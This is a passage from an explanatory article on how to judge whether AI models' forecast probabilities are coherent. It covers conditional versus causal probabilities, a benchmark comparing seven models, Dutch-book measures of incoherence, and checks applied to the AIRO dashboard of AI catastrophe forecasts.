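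The weight on the same Credit Crunch scenario depended almost entirely on which overall forecast was being matched. Staff at the New York Federal Reserve had seen trouble building in financial markets, and their forecast implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink. Matching it gave the scenario a weight of 0.24. A survey of professional forecasters implied only a 7% chance, and matching that gave a weight of 0.01.

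The 0.24 is also partly a product of the method, because Adrian and colleagues don't allow any scenario to outweigh the main forecast. The main forecast, the Credit Crunch and two optimistic scenarios all tied at 0.238. They call these numbers weights, not probabilities. A high weight means a scenario helps to reproduce the overall forecast better than the others on the list do, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will probably happen. The percentages a chatbot attaches to a best, middle and worst case may also be only relative weights.

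### Observing a price cut and making one

The firm's managers can't conclude from the invented table that holding prices steady would protect jobs, even though staff cuts have a 70% chance if the firm cuts prices and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The firm may be most likely to cut prices in years when its rival is hurting it most and it would cut staff anyway. Holding prices steady in such a year might even lead to more job losses.

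Observing A is different from bringing A about. A standard conditional probability covers the first case, such as how often the firm cuts staff among the futures in which it cuts prices. A manager choosing a price wants to know how the decision itself would change the chance of staff cuts.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2026) gives an example from politics. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes just because a weak economy under a Republican president helps the Democrats win and then continues into 2027. That wouldn't show that voting for the Democrats harms the economy.

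An AI forecast's conditional probabilities can be coherent without showing what effect the condition would have. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the model Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. It gave 62% if the US passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model's explanation was that Congress would pass such a law only after some enormous shock, which would probably involve the damage in question. The gap therefore doesn't show that a pause would make a disaster almost eight times as likely. The model put the chance of the law at 1.5%, so its overall estimate for the event should have been 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8%, or about 8.8%.

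A worked example from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a study of models' probabilities, helps show the size of the problem. It involves 500 fictional batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians chose slow or fast charging for each battery, and the table shows how many still held most of their charge after 500 cycles.

| Production line | Slow charging | Fast charging |
| --- | --- | --- |
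| Older | 22 of 108 (20%) | 20 of 113 (18%) |
| Newer | 182 of 233 (78%) | 31 of 46 (67%) |
| Both | 204 of 341 (60%) | 51 of 159 (32%) |

Batteries that had slow charging were much more likely to last than those that had fast charging (60% versus 32%). But the technicians used slow charging mainly on batteries from the newer line, which lasted longer under either method. To find the effect of charging alone, we can imagine giving all 500 batteries the same treatment. Since 44.2% of them came from the older line, 0.442 × 20.4% + 0.558 × 78.1%, or about 53%, would last if they all had slow charging. The same calculation for fast charging gives 45%, so the advantage of slow charging shrinks from 28 points to about 7.

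Statisticians call this the back-door adjustment, and they write the result as P(Y given do(X)) to distinguish it from the ordinary P(Y given X). It works here because we assume in the example that only the production line affected both the choice of charging and the life of the battery. For a real firm, nobody can list every such influence.

The law of total probability applies only to ordinary conditional probabilities. Of the 500 batteries, 51% lasted. Weighted by the number of batteries in each group, the observed rates of 60% and 32% average to exactly 51%, but the adjusted rates of 53% and 45% average to about 50%. The difference is small here but can be large, and an overall figure can even lie outside the range between two causal estimates. If a model's branches don't fit its overall estimate, that may be because it answered the causal question.

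FutureSearch has one tool for conditional forecasts, which cover events outside the user's control, and another for "decision forecasts", which cover choices. In a decision forecast, the user lists the options and the system forecasts the outcome under each. The system is instructed to imagine that it is in the room advising the person who is about to decide, and to consider how others would react.

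FutureSearch states four requirements for reading the results as causal. One specific person must make the decision and supply the background, and the decision must be soon and hard to reverse. These requirements rule out reasoning such as "if this law passes, something terrible must have happened first". A grant to a charity usually meets them, but a law that needs the agreement of Congress doesn't. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not solved its own example of the AI pause. Its evidence that the method works is fairly weak because it comes from reading the system's explanations, not from comparing the forecast effects with real ones.

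Alexander reports another approach from conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster could add more conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and compare futures that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 branches, which is far too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, although nobody has studied how well it works. The comparison would still go wrong if an important condition were missing. It would also go wrong if one of the conditions were a result of the decision, because holding that condition fixed would remove part of the decision's effect.

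### A test of seven models

Potash tested whether seven recent models obey the law of total probability. The models had to combine the probabilities of a hidden fact z, such as whether a news source is careful or careless, with the probabilities of an outcome X in each case.

In one question, three sources disagree about whether a fictional textile plant will close. The model sees how accurate careful and careless sources are, how often plants like this one close, and how each source has done in the past. It then has to answer several questions in separate conversations, so that it can't see its other answers and adjust them to fit. The correct answers are:

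| Question | Correct probability |
| --- | --- |
| Will the plant close? P(X) | 30.7% |
| Is the Gazette a careful source? P(z) | 25.8% |
| Is it a careless source? P(not z) | 74.2% |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? P(X given z) | 11.4% |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? P(X given not z) | 37.4% |

The Gazette reported that the plant would stay open, so closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful. Weighting the conditional probability in each branch by the probability of that branch gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which matches the direct answer.

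Suppose a model gets the last four answers right but puts the overall chance of closure at 35% instead of 30.7%. Potash measures the gap, or residual, in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The log-odds are −0.62 for 35% and −0.81 for 30.7%, so the residual is about +0.2. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

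A residual could mean that the model's answers vary a little each time. To check, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the residuals for one question are +0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average to zero and the problem is unstable answers, but if they are +0.3 every time, the model's judgments conflict. The study estimates the typical size of the residual that persists across wordings, after subtracting the variation that would remain in an average of three answers.

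| Model | Average residual (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Variation between wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
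| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The best two models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average, which is good enough for most decisions. Both were significantly more consistent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. The models in the middle are too close to rank with confidence.

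Gemini and GLM have the same average residual for different reasons. GLM's residual comes mostly from answers that change with the wording of the question, so averaging its answers over several wordings would reduce it. Gemini's answers vary about as much between wordings, but part of its residual persists across them, and asking again would not remove that part. DeepSeek's answers were exactly consistent on most questions but badly and repeatedly off on a few, which is why its persistent residual is larger than its average residual.

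No simple correction would fix these errors. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its branches implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower. For most models, the size and direction of the gap depended mainly on the question.

All seven models were almost perfectly consistent when the prompt stated every number and the question was a straightforward calculation. They did worse when the prompt used words such as "usually", and worst when the outcome was also a claim with several linked parts, for example that a certain company publishes a certain author who writes about certain subjects. On this last type of question, the average residual was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Near 50%, a residual of 0.80 is a gap of about 19 points. These questions probably resemble scenario analyses most closely, since a scenario is also a chain of linked claims with few exact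 numbers.

Checking whether the probabilities add up to 100% would not have revealed any of this, because each model's probabilities for the hidden fact typically came within two points of that total. The models also did well on the battery questions, which tested whether they could tell observed rates from causal effects. Only two answers, one from DeepSeek and one from GLM, gave the observed rate when the question asked for the causal one. But there were only five battery questions, and each told the model exactly what to adjust for.

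### What a large gap reveals about accuracy

Because these questions have known answers, Potash could compare consistency with accuracy. In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. The rank correlations were between 0.40 and 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Direct answers were on average two to five times as far from the truth when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1.

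Part of this follows from arithmetic, because if the direct answer and the answer calculated from the branches are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful to readers of a forecast because they can see it long before the outcome.

The gap between the direct answer and the one from the branches doesn't show which to trust. When the two were inconsistent, the answer from the branches was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Across all questions, it was closer than the direct answer between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model. Splitting a question into conditions is therefore good for finding problems but doesn't reliably produce a better estimate.

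Longer reasoning didn't make the models more consistent. The two most consistent wrote the least before answering, about 400 and 500 tokens, while DeepSeek wrote 16,900 and came third. Comparisons between companies' models can mislead, since the models differ in many other ways and the seven didn't all use the same reasoning-effort setting. Potash therefore also compared each model's results across the three wordings of each question. Answers to the wording that produced more reasoning were no more consistent than answers to the others.

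All of these results come from constructed questions, only 90 of which count towards the averages, and each prompt contained everything the model needed. A forecast about a real firm requires outside knowledge and has no known correct probability, so the gaps could well be larger. But a chatbot usually writes a whole scenario table in one answer, so it can adjust later numbers to fit earlier ones. That could make the gaps smaller without improving the forecasts.

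### Conditional forecasts of future events

There is less evidence on how well models handle conditions when they forecast real events. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. His essay seems to be the only public account of the test, and it includes no model names or figures.

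The experts he spoke to thought that AIs were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), but expected them to improve gradually. They weren't willing to guess how AIs compared with an average smart person. On ordinary questions, AIs have probably caught up with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. That comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

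The institute has published results on a related skill, forecasting two events together. In the first version of its ForecastBench test, half of the questions for models paired two events, such as whether the US stock market will reach a record high and whether the US will enter a recession. The models had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes. Conditional probabilities can be calculated from these answers, since P(B given A) is the probability of both A and B divided by the probability of A.

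Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, found that models were much worse at these pairs. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. On single questions, the best model scored 0.122 and superforecasters scored 0.096. With the pairs included, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130 and superforecasters scored 0.076, which made the gap between them about twice as wide.

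The superforecasters never saw the paired questions. Karger and colleagues multiplied the superforecasters' forecasts for the single questions as if the events were independent, which ignores any link between, for example, a stock market record and a recession. People who could account for such links should do better, so the true gap between superforecasters and models was probably wider than measured. But the models tested were from 2024 and much weaker than current ones.

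Newer results for pairs are hard to find. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes an updated ForecastBench with 500 single yes-or-no questions in each round and doesn't mention pairs. The finding that AI has caught up with superforecasters therefore may not apply to joint or conditional forecasts.

Real events are also limited as a test because only one branch happens. Nobody will find out what the firm would have done if it had kept its prices steady. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations build cities and compete. They save a game, change one thing, and let the computer play on. They can then see what the change leads to, so they can score causal forecasts as well as ordinary ones.

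One of the first two trials switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other gave a civilisation 500 gold. Nine models forecast what would happen, both with and without being told about the change. Being told brought every model's average forecast slightly closer to the actual result in both trials.

Claude Opus 4.5 still had difficulty with the task in a separate check. Its Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, so adding an "if" did not by itself reduce accuracy. When the condition was a switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues describe these trials, which used only two kinds of change in one game, as demonstrations.

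## How can a reader check whether a set of probabilities is consistent?

A reader can catch many inconsistencies by hand with a few simple rules. A set of probabilities can satisfy all of these rules and still be inconsistent, but a short computer program can run a complete test.

### Preparing the list

A reader can start by writing each row as a full sentence, with its deadline, threshold and any condition. Two rows that look like the same outcome may correctly have different probabilities if their deadlines differ, as with "the firm cuts staff" (within twelve months) and "redundancies" (by the end of the calendar year).

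The reader can then work out how any two outcomes are related by listing the four cases (both happen, only the first happens, only the second happens, or neither happens) and crossing out those that can't occur.

| Impossible cases | Relationship | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Mutually exclusive | The firm's first price cut comes in spring; it comes in autumn |
| Neither | Exhaustive | The firm has at least 100 employees at year's end; it has at most 150 |
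| Both, and neither | Complements | The firm cuts its prices; it does not |
| Only the first | The first implies the second | The firm cuts prices by at least 10%; it cuts prices |
| Only the first, and only the second | One outcome in two wordings | A rival buys the firm; the firm is sold to a rival |

It is easy to misjudge how questions are related. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write sets of related questions for testing other models. They then had a model check every set and reject those without the intended relationship, such as pairs in which the second question was not the opposite of the first. Without that check, they would have counted some correct answers as inconsistent.

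### The rules in order

The table gives the rules in a sensible order for checking, with examples based on the invented forecast for the firm.

| Test | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Price cuts 60%, no price cuts 40% |
| Two wordings | P(A) = P(A, reworded) | "Cuts prices" and "lowers its prices" are both 60% |
| Partition | P(E1) + P(E2) + … + P(En) = 1 | Fewer, the same number of or more employees: 50% + 30% + 20% |
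| Implication | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | A price cut of 10% or more has at most a 60% chance |
| Later deadline | P(A by a date) ≤ P(A by a later date) | Price cuts within six months have at most a 60% chance |
| Both | max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | Price and staff cuts: between 10% and 50% |
| Either | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 60% + 50% − 42% = 68% |
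| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 60% × 70% = 42% |
| Two branches | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 42% + 8% = 50% |

The order of the rules matters because the later ones use numbers that the earlier ones check. If a model gives 60% for price cuts and 50% for no price cuts, calculating the chance of staff cuts from the two branches is pointless until somebody settles which number to use.

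A reader can compare the probabilities given for two wordings of the same event. The other rules depend on these being equal, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can update their probabilities correctly, treats this as a precondition for coherence. If the probability of event A changes with the wording, there is no single value of P(A) to put into the formulas.

The rule for deadlines applies only to outcomes that "happen by" a date. For outcomes such as "the firm is still independent at the end of June", the probability cannot rise as the date gets later. For outcomes on a single day, such as "oil closes above $80 on 30 June", the probability can rise or fall from one date to the next.

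### Allowing for rounding

A model that rounds to the nearest whole percent can be off by up to half a point on each number. Two complements can therefore add up to between 99% and 101%, and a partition with six options can add up to between 97% and 103%. If every number in the set is a multiple of 5, the model has probably rounded to the nearest 5%. Each number can then be off by up to 2.5 points, so the six options could add up to between 85% and 115% even if the unrounded probabilities add up to 100%.

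A reader can check a product by multiplying the lowest values that the numbers could have had before rounding, then the highest. A stated 60% could have been anything from 59.5% to 60.5%, and a stated 70% anything from 69.5% to 70.5%. Their product is between 41.4% and 42.7%, so 41%, 42% or 43% would be consistent for price and staff cuts together.

Readers don't need to allow for rounding when they apply the rules for implication and deadlines, because rounding can make two numbers equal but can't reverse their order. If a model gives 31% for a price cut of at least 10% and 30% for any price cut, rounding can't explain the inconsistency.

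A model's answers also vary a little from one run to the next. Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody should discard an election forecast because it gives a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in another. They counted a set as inconsistent only if it was at least as far off as giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

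Suppose a model gives these six probabilities for the firm:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Price cuts (A) | 60% |
| Staff cuts (B) | 50% |
| A takeover (C) | 20% |
| A and B | 10% |
| A and C | 5% |
| B and C | 5% |

Every pair passes. For price and staff cuts, the chance of both must be between 10% and 50%, and it is 10%. For each of the other two pairs, it must be between 0% and 20%, and it is 5%.

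However, the six numbers can't all be right. In a grid of 100 equally likely years, the first three rows of the table would put 130 ticks in 100 years, so at least 30 ticks must be extra, meaning that they share a year with an earlier tick. A year with two ticks has one extra tick and one pair of outcomes, and a year with three ticks has two extra ticks and three pairs. There must therefore be at least as many pairs as extra ticks, which means at least 30 pairs, but the model's figures give only 10 + 5 + 5 = 20.

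A reader can't find this problem with any rule that covers only two outcomes at a time. Adding a rule for three outcomes could still miss the same kind of problem among four.

### The complete test

The complete test looks for a single probability distribution that agrees with every stated number. It has three steps:

1. List every possible combination of outcomes, leaving out those that are logically impossible.
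2. Make a table with a row for each stated probability and a column for each combination. Enter 1 if the outcome holds in that combination and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Look for probabilities for the combinations that are never negative, add up to 1 and reproduce every stated number.

As an example, take a model that gives price cuts 60%, staff cuts 50% and both together 5%. There are four combinations.

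| Outcome | Both | Price cuts only | Staff cuts only | Neither | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price cuts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Staff cuts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Price and staff cuts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

Call the unknown probabilities of the four combinations x1, x2, x3 and x4. The table then gives these equations:

- x1 + x2 = 0.60
- x1 + x3 = 0.50
- x1 = 0.05
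- x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 = 1

The third equation gives "both" 5%, which leaves 55% for price cuts only and 45% for staff cuts only. These three add up to 105%, so "neither" would need a probability of −5%. No probability distribution allows that, so the set is incoherent.

With more outcomes, there are usually many more unknowns than equations, so the reader needs a linear program. This is a standard calculation that finds the best values for a set of unknowns when every constraint is a weighted sum. Free software can solve it, and a chatbot can write the few lines of code, although somebody should check the chatbot's list of combinations.

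The same test works for conditional probabilities. "Staff cuts have a 70% chance if the firm cuts prices" becomes x1 = 0.7 × (x1 + x2), which still uses only weighted sums of the unknowns.

### De Finetti's theorem and the size of an inconsistency

De Finetti's 1937 theorem connects this test to betting. For any finite list of outcomes, the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets at those probabilities that is certain to lose the forecaster money. If some distribution matches all the stated probabilities, every bet at those probabilities breaks even on average under that distribution, so no set of bets can profit whatever happens.

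The theorem also provides a way to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. The forecaster is treated as willing to buy or sell any ticket that pays $1 if an outcome happens, at the stated probability, so a ticket for an outcome at 60% costs 60 cents. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked, where the total stake is the face value of all the tickets bought or sold.

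This profit equals the smallest change that would make the set coherent, where the size of a change is its largest shift in any one number. In symbols, let p_i be the stated probability of outcome i, b_i the stake on it (negative if the bettor sells), and M_ij the entry of 1 or 0 for outcome i in combination j. Then:

max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) = min over x of max over i of |Σ_j M_ij x_j − p_i|

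The stakes on the left must satisfy Σ|b_i| ≤ 1, and x on the right can be any distribution over the combinations.

The guaranteed profit can't be larger than the change. If there is a coherent set in which every number is within 5 points of the stated one, any bets at the coherent prices would break even on average. The stated prices differ from these by at most 5 cents per ticket, so the bettor's average profit is at most 5 cents per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average, so it is also at most 5 cents.

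It is harder to show that the bettor can always reach this limit. Andrews and Sarkar do this with the minimax theorem from game theory. In the game, the bettor chooses the bets, an opponent chooses the probabilities of the combinations, and the score is the bettor's average profit. According to the theorem, the score under best play is the same whichever player chooses first.

If the bettor goes first, the opponent puts all the probability on the combination worst for those bets, so the score is the guaranteed profit. If the opponent goes first, the bettor stakes everything on the number furthest from the opponent's distribution. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible, and the score is the smallest change needed to make the numbers consistent. Since the score is the same whoever goes first, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest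 change.

### Two cases by hand

In the earlier example, price cuts are at 60%, staff cuts at 50% and both at 5%. The chance of both is too low given the other two numbers, so the bettor buys a "both" ticket for 5 cents and sells a price-cut ticket for 60 cents and a staff-cut ticket for 50 cents, which brings in $1.05 overall.

| What happens | Net payment by the bettor | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
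| Price cuts and staff cuts | $1 + $1 − $1 = $1 | $0.05 |
| Price cuts only | $1 | $0.05 |
| Staff cuts only | $1 | $0.05 |
| Neither | $0 | $1.05 |

The guaranteed profit is 5 cents on three $1 tickets, or 1/60 of the stake (about 1.7%). No other bets can guarantee a larger share, because the probabilities can be made consistent by changing each one by no more than 1/60. The chance of price cuts falls to 58.3%, the chance of staff cuts falls to 48.3%, and the chance of both rises to 6.7%. The firm then has a 51.7% chance of cutting only prices, a 41.7% chance of cutting only staff and no chance of doing neither. Together with the 6.7% chance of both, these add up to 100% apart from rounding.

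In the second case, a model gives the three options in a partition 50%, 40% and 25%, a total of 115%. The bettor sells one ticket on each option and receives $1.15. Exactly one option happens, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 15 cents, which is 0.05 per dollar staked. The nearest coherent set is 45%, 35% and 20%, which lowers each option by 5 points.

The six probabilities that passed every pairwise check also allow a sure profit. The bettor sells a ticket on each of the three single outcomes for a total of $1.30 and buys one on each of the three pairs for a total of 20 cents, which leaves $1.10. If one or two of the outcomes happen, the bettor pays out a net $1. If none or all three happen, the net payment is zero. The bettor therefore makes at least 10 cents on six tickets, or 1/60 of a dollar per ticket, as before.

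Real forecasts by models allow the same kind of bet. In one set from Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock returns, the chance of a small fall was 40.00% and the chance of a small rise (or no change) was 38.33%, but the chance of either was 81.67%. Buying the first two tickets costs 78.33 cents and selling the third brings in 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the profit is about 3.3 cents on three tickets, or 0.011 per dollar staked.

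### Reading the measure

One rounding allowance covers the whole set because of the link between profit and change. If a coherent forecaster rounds every number, each moves by at most half a rounding step, so the profit is also at most half a step. This is 0.005 for whole percentages and 0.025 for multiples of 5%.

The larger allowance covers only one of the two cases above. If the model rounds to the nearest 5%, then 60%, 50% and 5% could be rounded from the coherent 58.3%, 48.3% and 6.7%. But the partition's profit of 0.05 is too large for rounding to explain.

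Adding outcomes to a set can't reduce the profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets. A model may therefore look more coherent than another only because it gave probabilities for fewer outcomes, so a fair comparison should use the same outcomes for both.

The measure also gives too little weight to errors in small probabilities. Suppose a model gives one outcome 50% and its complement 60%, and another outcome 89% and its complement 1%. The totals are 110% and 90%, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05 in both cases. But in the second case the complement is either 1% or 11%, depending on which number is right, and someone buying insurance would care a lot about the difference.

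Paleka and colleagues use a different, logarithmic measure of betting profit that is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. Their formula gives the first pair a score of about 0.010 and the second about 0.057. A logarithmic measure is probably better for a list of rare disasters.

None of these measures can identify which number is wrong. In the partition that sums to 115%, one option might be 15 points too high, or three might each be 5 points too high. The bets and the profit are the same in either case.

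### How quickly the list of combinations grows

If yes-or-no outcomes are not logically linked, each new one doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty outcomes have about a million combinations and thirty have more than a billion.

Logical links can greatly reduce the number of possible combinations. A partition with 30 options has 30 combinations, because exactly one option happens. A nested list of 30 price thresholds has 31, because the price can clear any number of them from 0 to 30. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, a stock's return each day falls into one of four ranges, so four days have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations.

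In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews notes that a computer can solve the linear program in time polynomial in the number of combinations and outcomes. The work therefore grows fairly slowly as the table gets bigger, but the table itself can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method is fast on every possible set. The problem is hard even when every statement in a long list has a probability of 100%, because the set is then coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and that is itself hard to decide.

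A "yes" answer is still easy to check once someone has found it, because if any distribution agrees with n stated probabilities, there is one that gives nonzero probability to at most n + 1 combinations, even if billions are possible. If the answer is "no", there is a set of bets, each fair at the stated probabilities, that together lose money in every outcome. For a scenario table with about ten rows, a laptop can run the complete test almost instantly.

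### A real case: AIRO

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by leading AI models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research every week and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the median of their forecasts from 10 September:

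| Deadline | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Both columns rise with the deadline, as they must. Subtracting each row from the next gives the chance that the first AI-caused catastrophe comes between those two deadlines, about 5.5% for 2030 to 2050 and 6.3% for 2050 to 2100.

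Each number in the AI column is also lower than the one beside it. This comparison tests consistency only if every AI-caused catastrophe counts as a catastrophe from any cause. The launch post defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, and describes the AI version as a catastrophe "in which AI was the proximate cause". With the same death toll and deadline in both questions, any event that meets the AI definition also meets the general one.

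A small difference in wording between the two questions could break the implication. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of over a tenth of the population living when those years began. It used this definition for both AI-related catastrophes and those from any cause, so the implication holds there. But if only the general question had a five-year limit, an AI-caused famine that killed just over 10% of humanity over ten years would count for the AI question and not for the general one. The AI probability could then be higher without any inconsistency.

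Other AIRO outcomes are not nested. The models also forecast "AI-enabled human disempowerment", which could happen without mass deaths, so its probability could be above or below that of an AI-caused catastrophe. For cyber incidents, epidemics and misalignment incidents, AIRO sets thresholds of either deaths or equivalent harm, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. A 10% chance of reaching that threshold is therefore consistent with a much lower chance of 100,000 deaths.

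The simple checks are enough for the eight numbers in the table. An example with 10,000 equally likely versions of the future, numbered from 1, shows why. A catastrophe from any cause happens within 12 months in the first 4 versions, by 2030 in the first 110, by 2050 in the first 850 and by 2100 in the first 1,900. An AI-caused catastrophe happens by the same dates in version 1, the first 47, the first 600 and the first 1,230. These versions reproduce all eight probabilities, and an AI-caused catastrophe never happens without a catastrophe from any cause. The set is therefore coherent, and nobody could make a Dutch book against it.

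The 2.5-point gap between the columns for 2050 is the chance that at least one catastrophe happens by then but AI causes none. The chance of a non-AI catastrophe could be higher, because both kinds could happen by 2050.

The institute's experts gave lower probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The forecasters disagree with each other, but this doesn't make either set inconsistent.

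### The factor of 1.42

AIRO also has conditional forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for the general ability of AI models. The forecasting models first predict the highest score any AI will have in six months, with a median forecast of 176 for March 2027. They then forecast the risks again under an assumption about that score. If the score is high, the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 is multiplied by 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

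Whether 1.42 is consistent with the overall forecast depends on exactly what the models assumed. The launch post describes the conditions in general as scores above or below the median, but says that for the 1.42 each model assumed "its own 75th-percentile" score. That could mean a score of at least that level or exactly that level. The overall probability has to be the weighted average of the branches, which has different consequences for each reading:

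| Assumption | Chance of the assumption | Highest possible factor | Factor if the assumption is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above the median | 50% | 2 | 0.58 |
| Score at or above the 75th percentile | 25% | 4 | 0.86 |
| Score exactly at the 75th percentile | Very small | Very large | Close to 1 |

For the first row, 0.5 × 1.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 1, so the risk with a below-median score would have to be about 0.27%. The above-median factor can't be higher than 2, because that half would then account for more than the whole risk. For the second row, 0.25 × 1.42 + 0.75 × 0.86 = 1.

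The factor passes under all three readings, but the test is almost uninformative under the last one, because a single exact score is so unlikely that even a factor of 10 might barely change the overall probability. A better test would also need the forecast for a low score, stated in the same way.

### Medians of coherent forecasts can be incoherent

AIRO's published figures are medians, and the median of several coherent forecasts isn't always coherent. Suppose three models forecast the same partition:

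| Forecast | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Model Y | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Model Z | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |
| Average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Each model's probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 150%. A different model gave each option 0%, and that single 0% doesn't lower the option's median. The averages add up to 100% because an average of several probability distributions is itself a probability distribution.

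Medians preserve order. If every model gives an AI-caused catastrophe a probability no higher than a catastrophe from any cause, the medians will follow the same order. Likewise, if every model gives an event at least as high a probability by a later deadline as by an earlier one, so will the medians. And if each model's probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 100%, the medians will too. So if AIRO's medians had failed one of the order tests, at least one model would have been incoherent. Passing doesn't show that all four models are coherent, since one model's mistake may not show in the median.

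The dashboard also gives each model's forecasts separately, so a reader can run the checks on each model and see how much using the median affects the result. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra, and the median of the four was 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two must add up to 12%. The average of all four is therefore (1.5 + 12 + 7.5) / 4, or about 5.3%.

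Ratios have a similar problem. Dividing AIRO's 6% by its 8.5% gives AI a 71% share of the risk by 2050, but this ratio of medians may not match the typical model's ratio. In the expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median. AI's median share of the risk by 2100 was about 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

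Averaging different models' probabilities can still break the rule for conditional probabilities. Suppose one model gives price cuts a 20% chance, and staff cuts a 100% chance if the firm cuts prices. Another model gives 80% and 0% for the same two probabilities. Both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of both cuts. But the models' own figures for both cuts are 20% and 0%, which average to 10%. Dividing that 10% by the 50% average chance of price cuts gives a consistent conditional probability of 20%.

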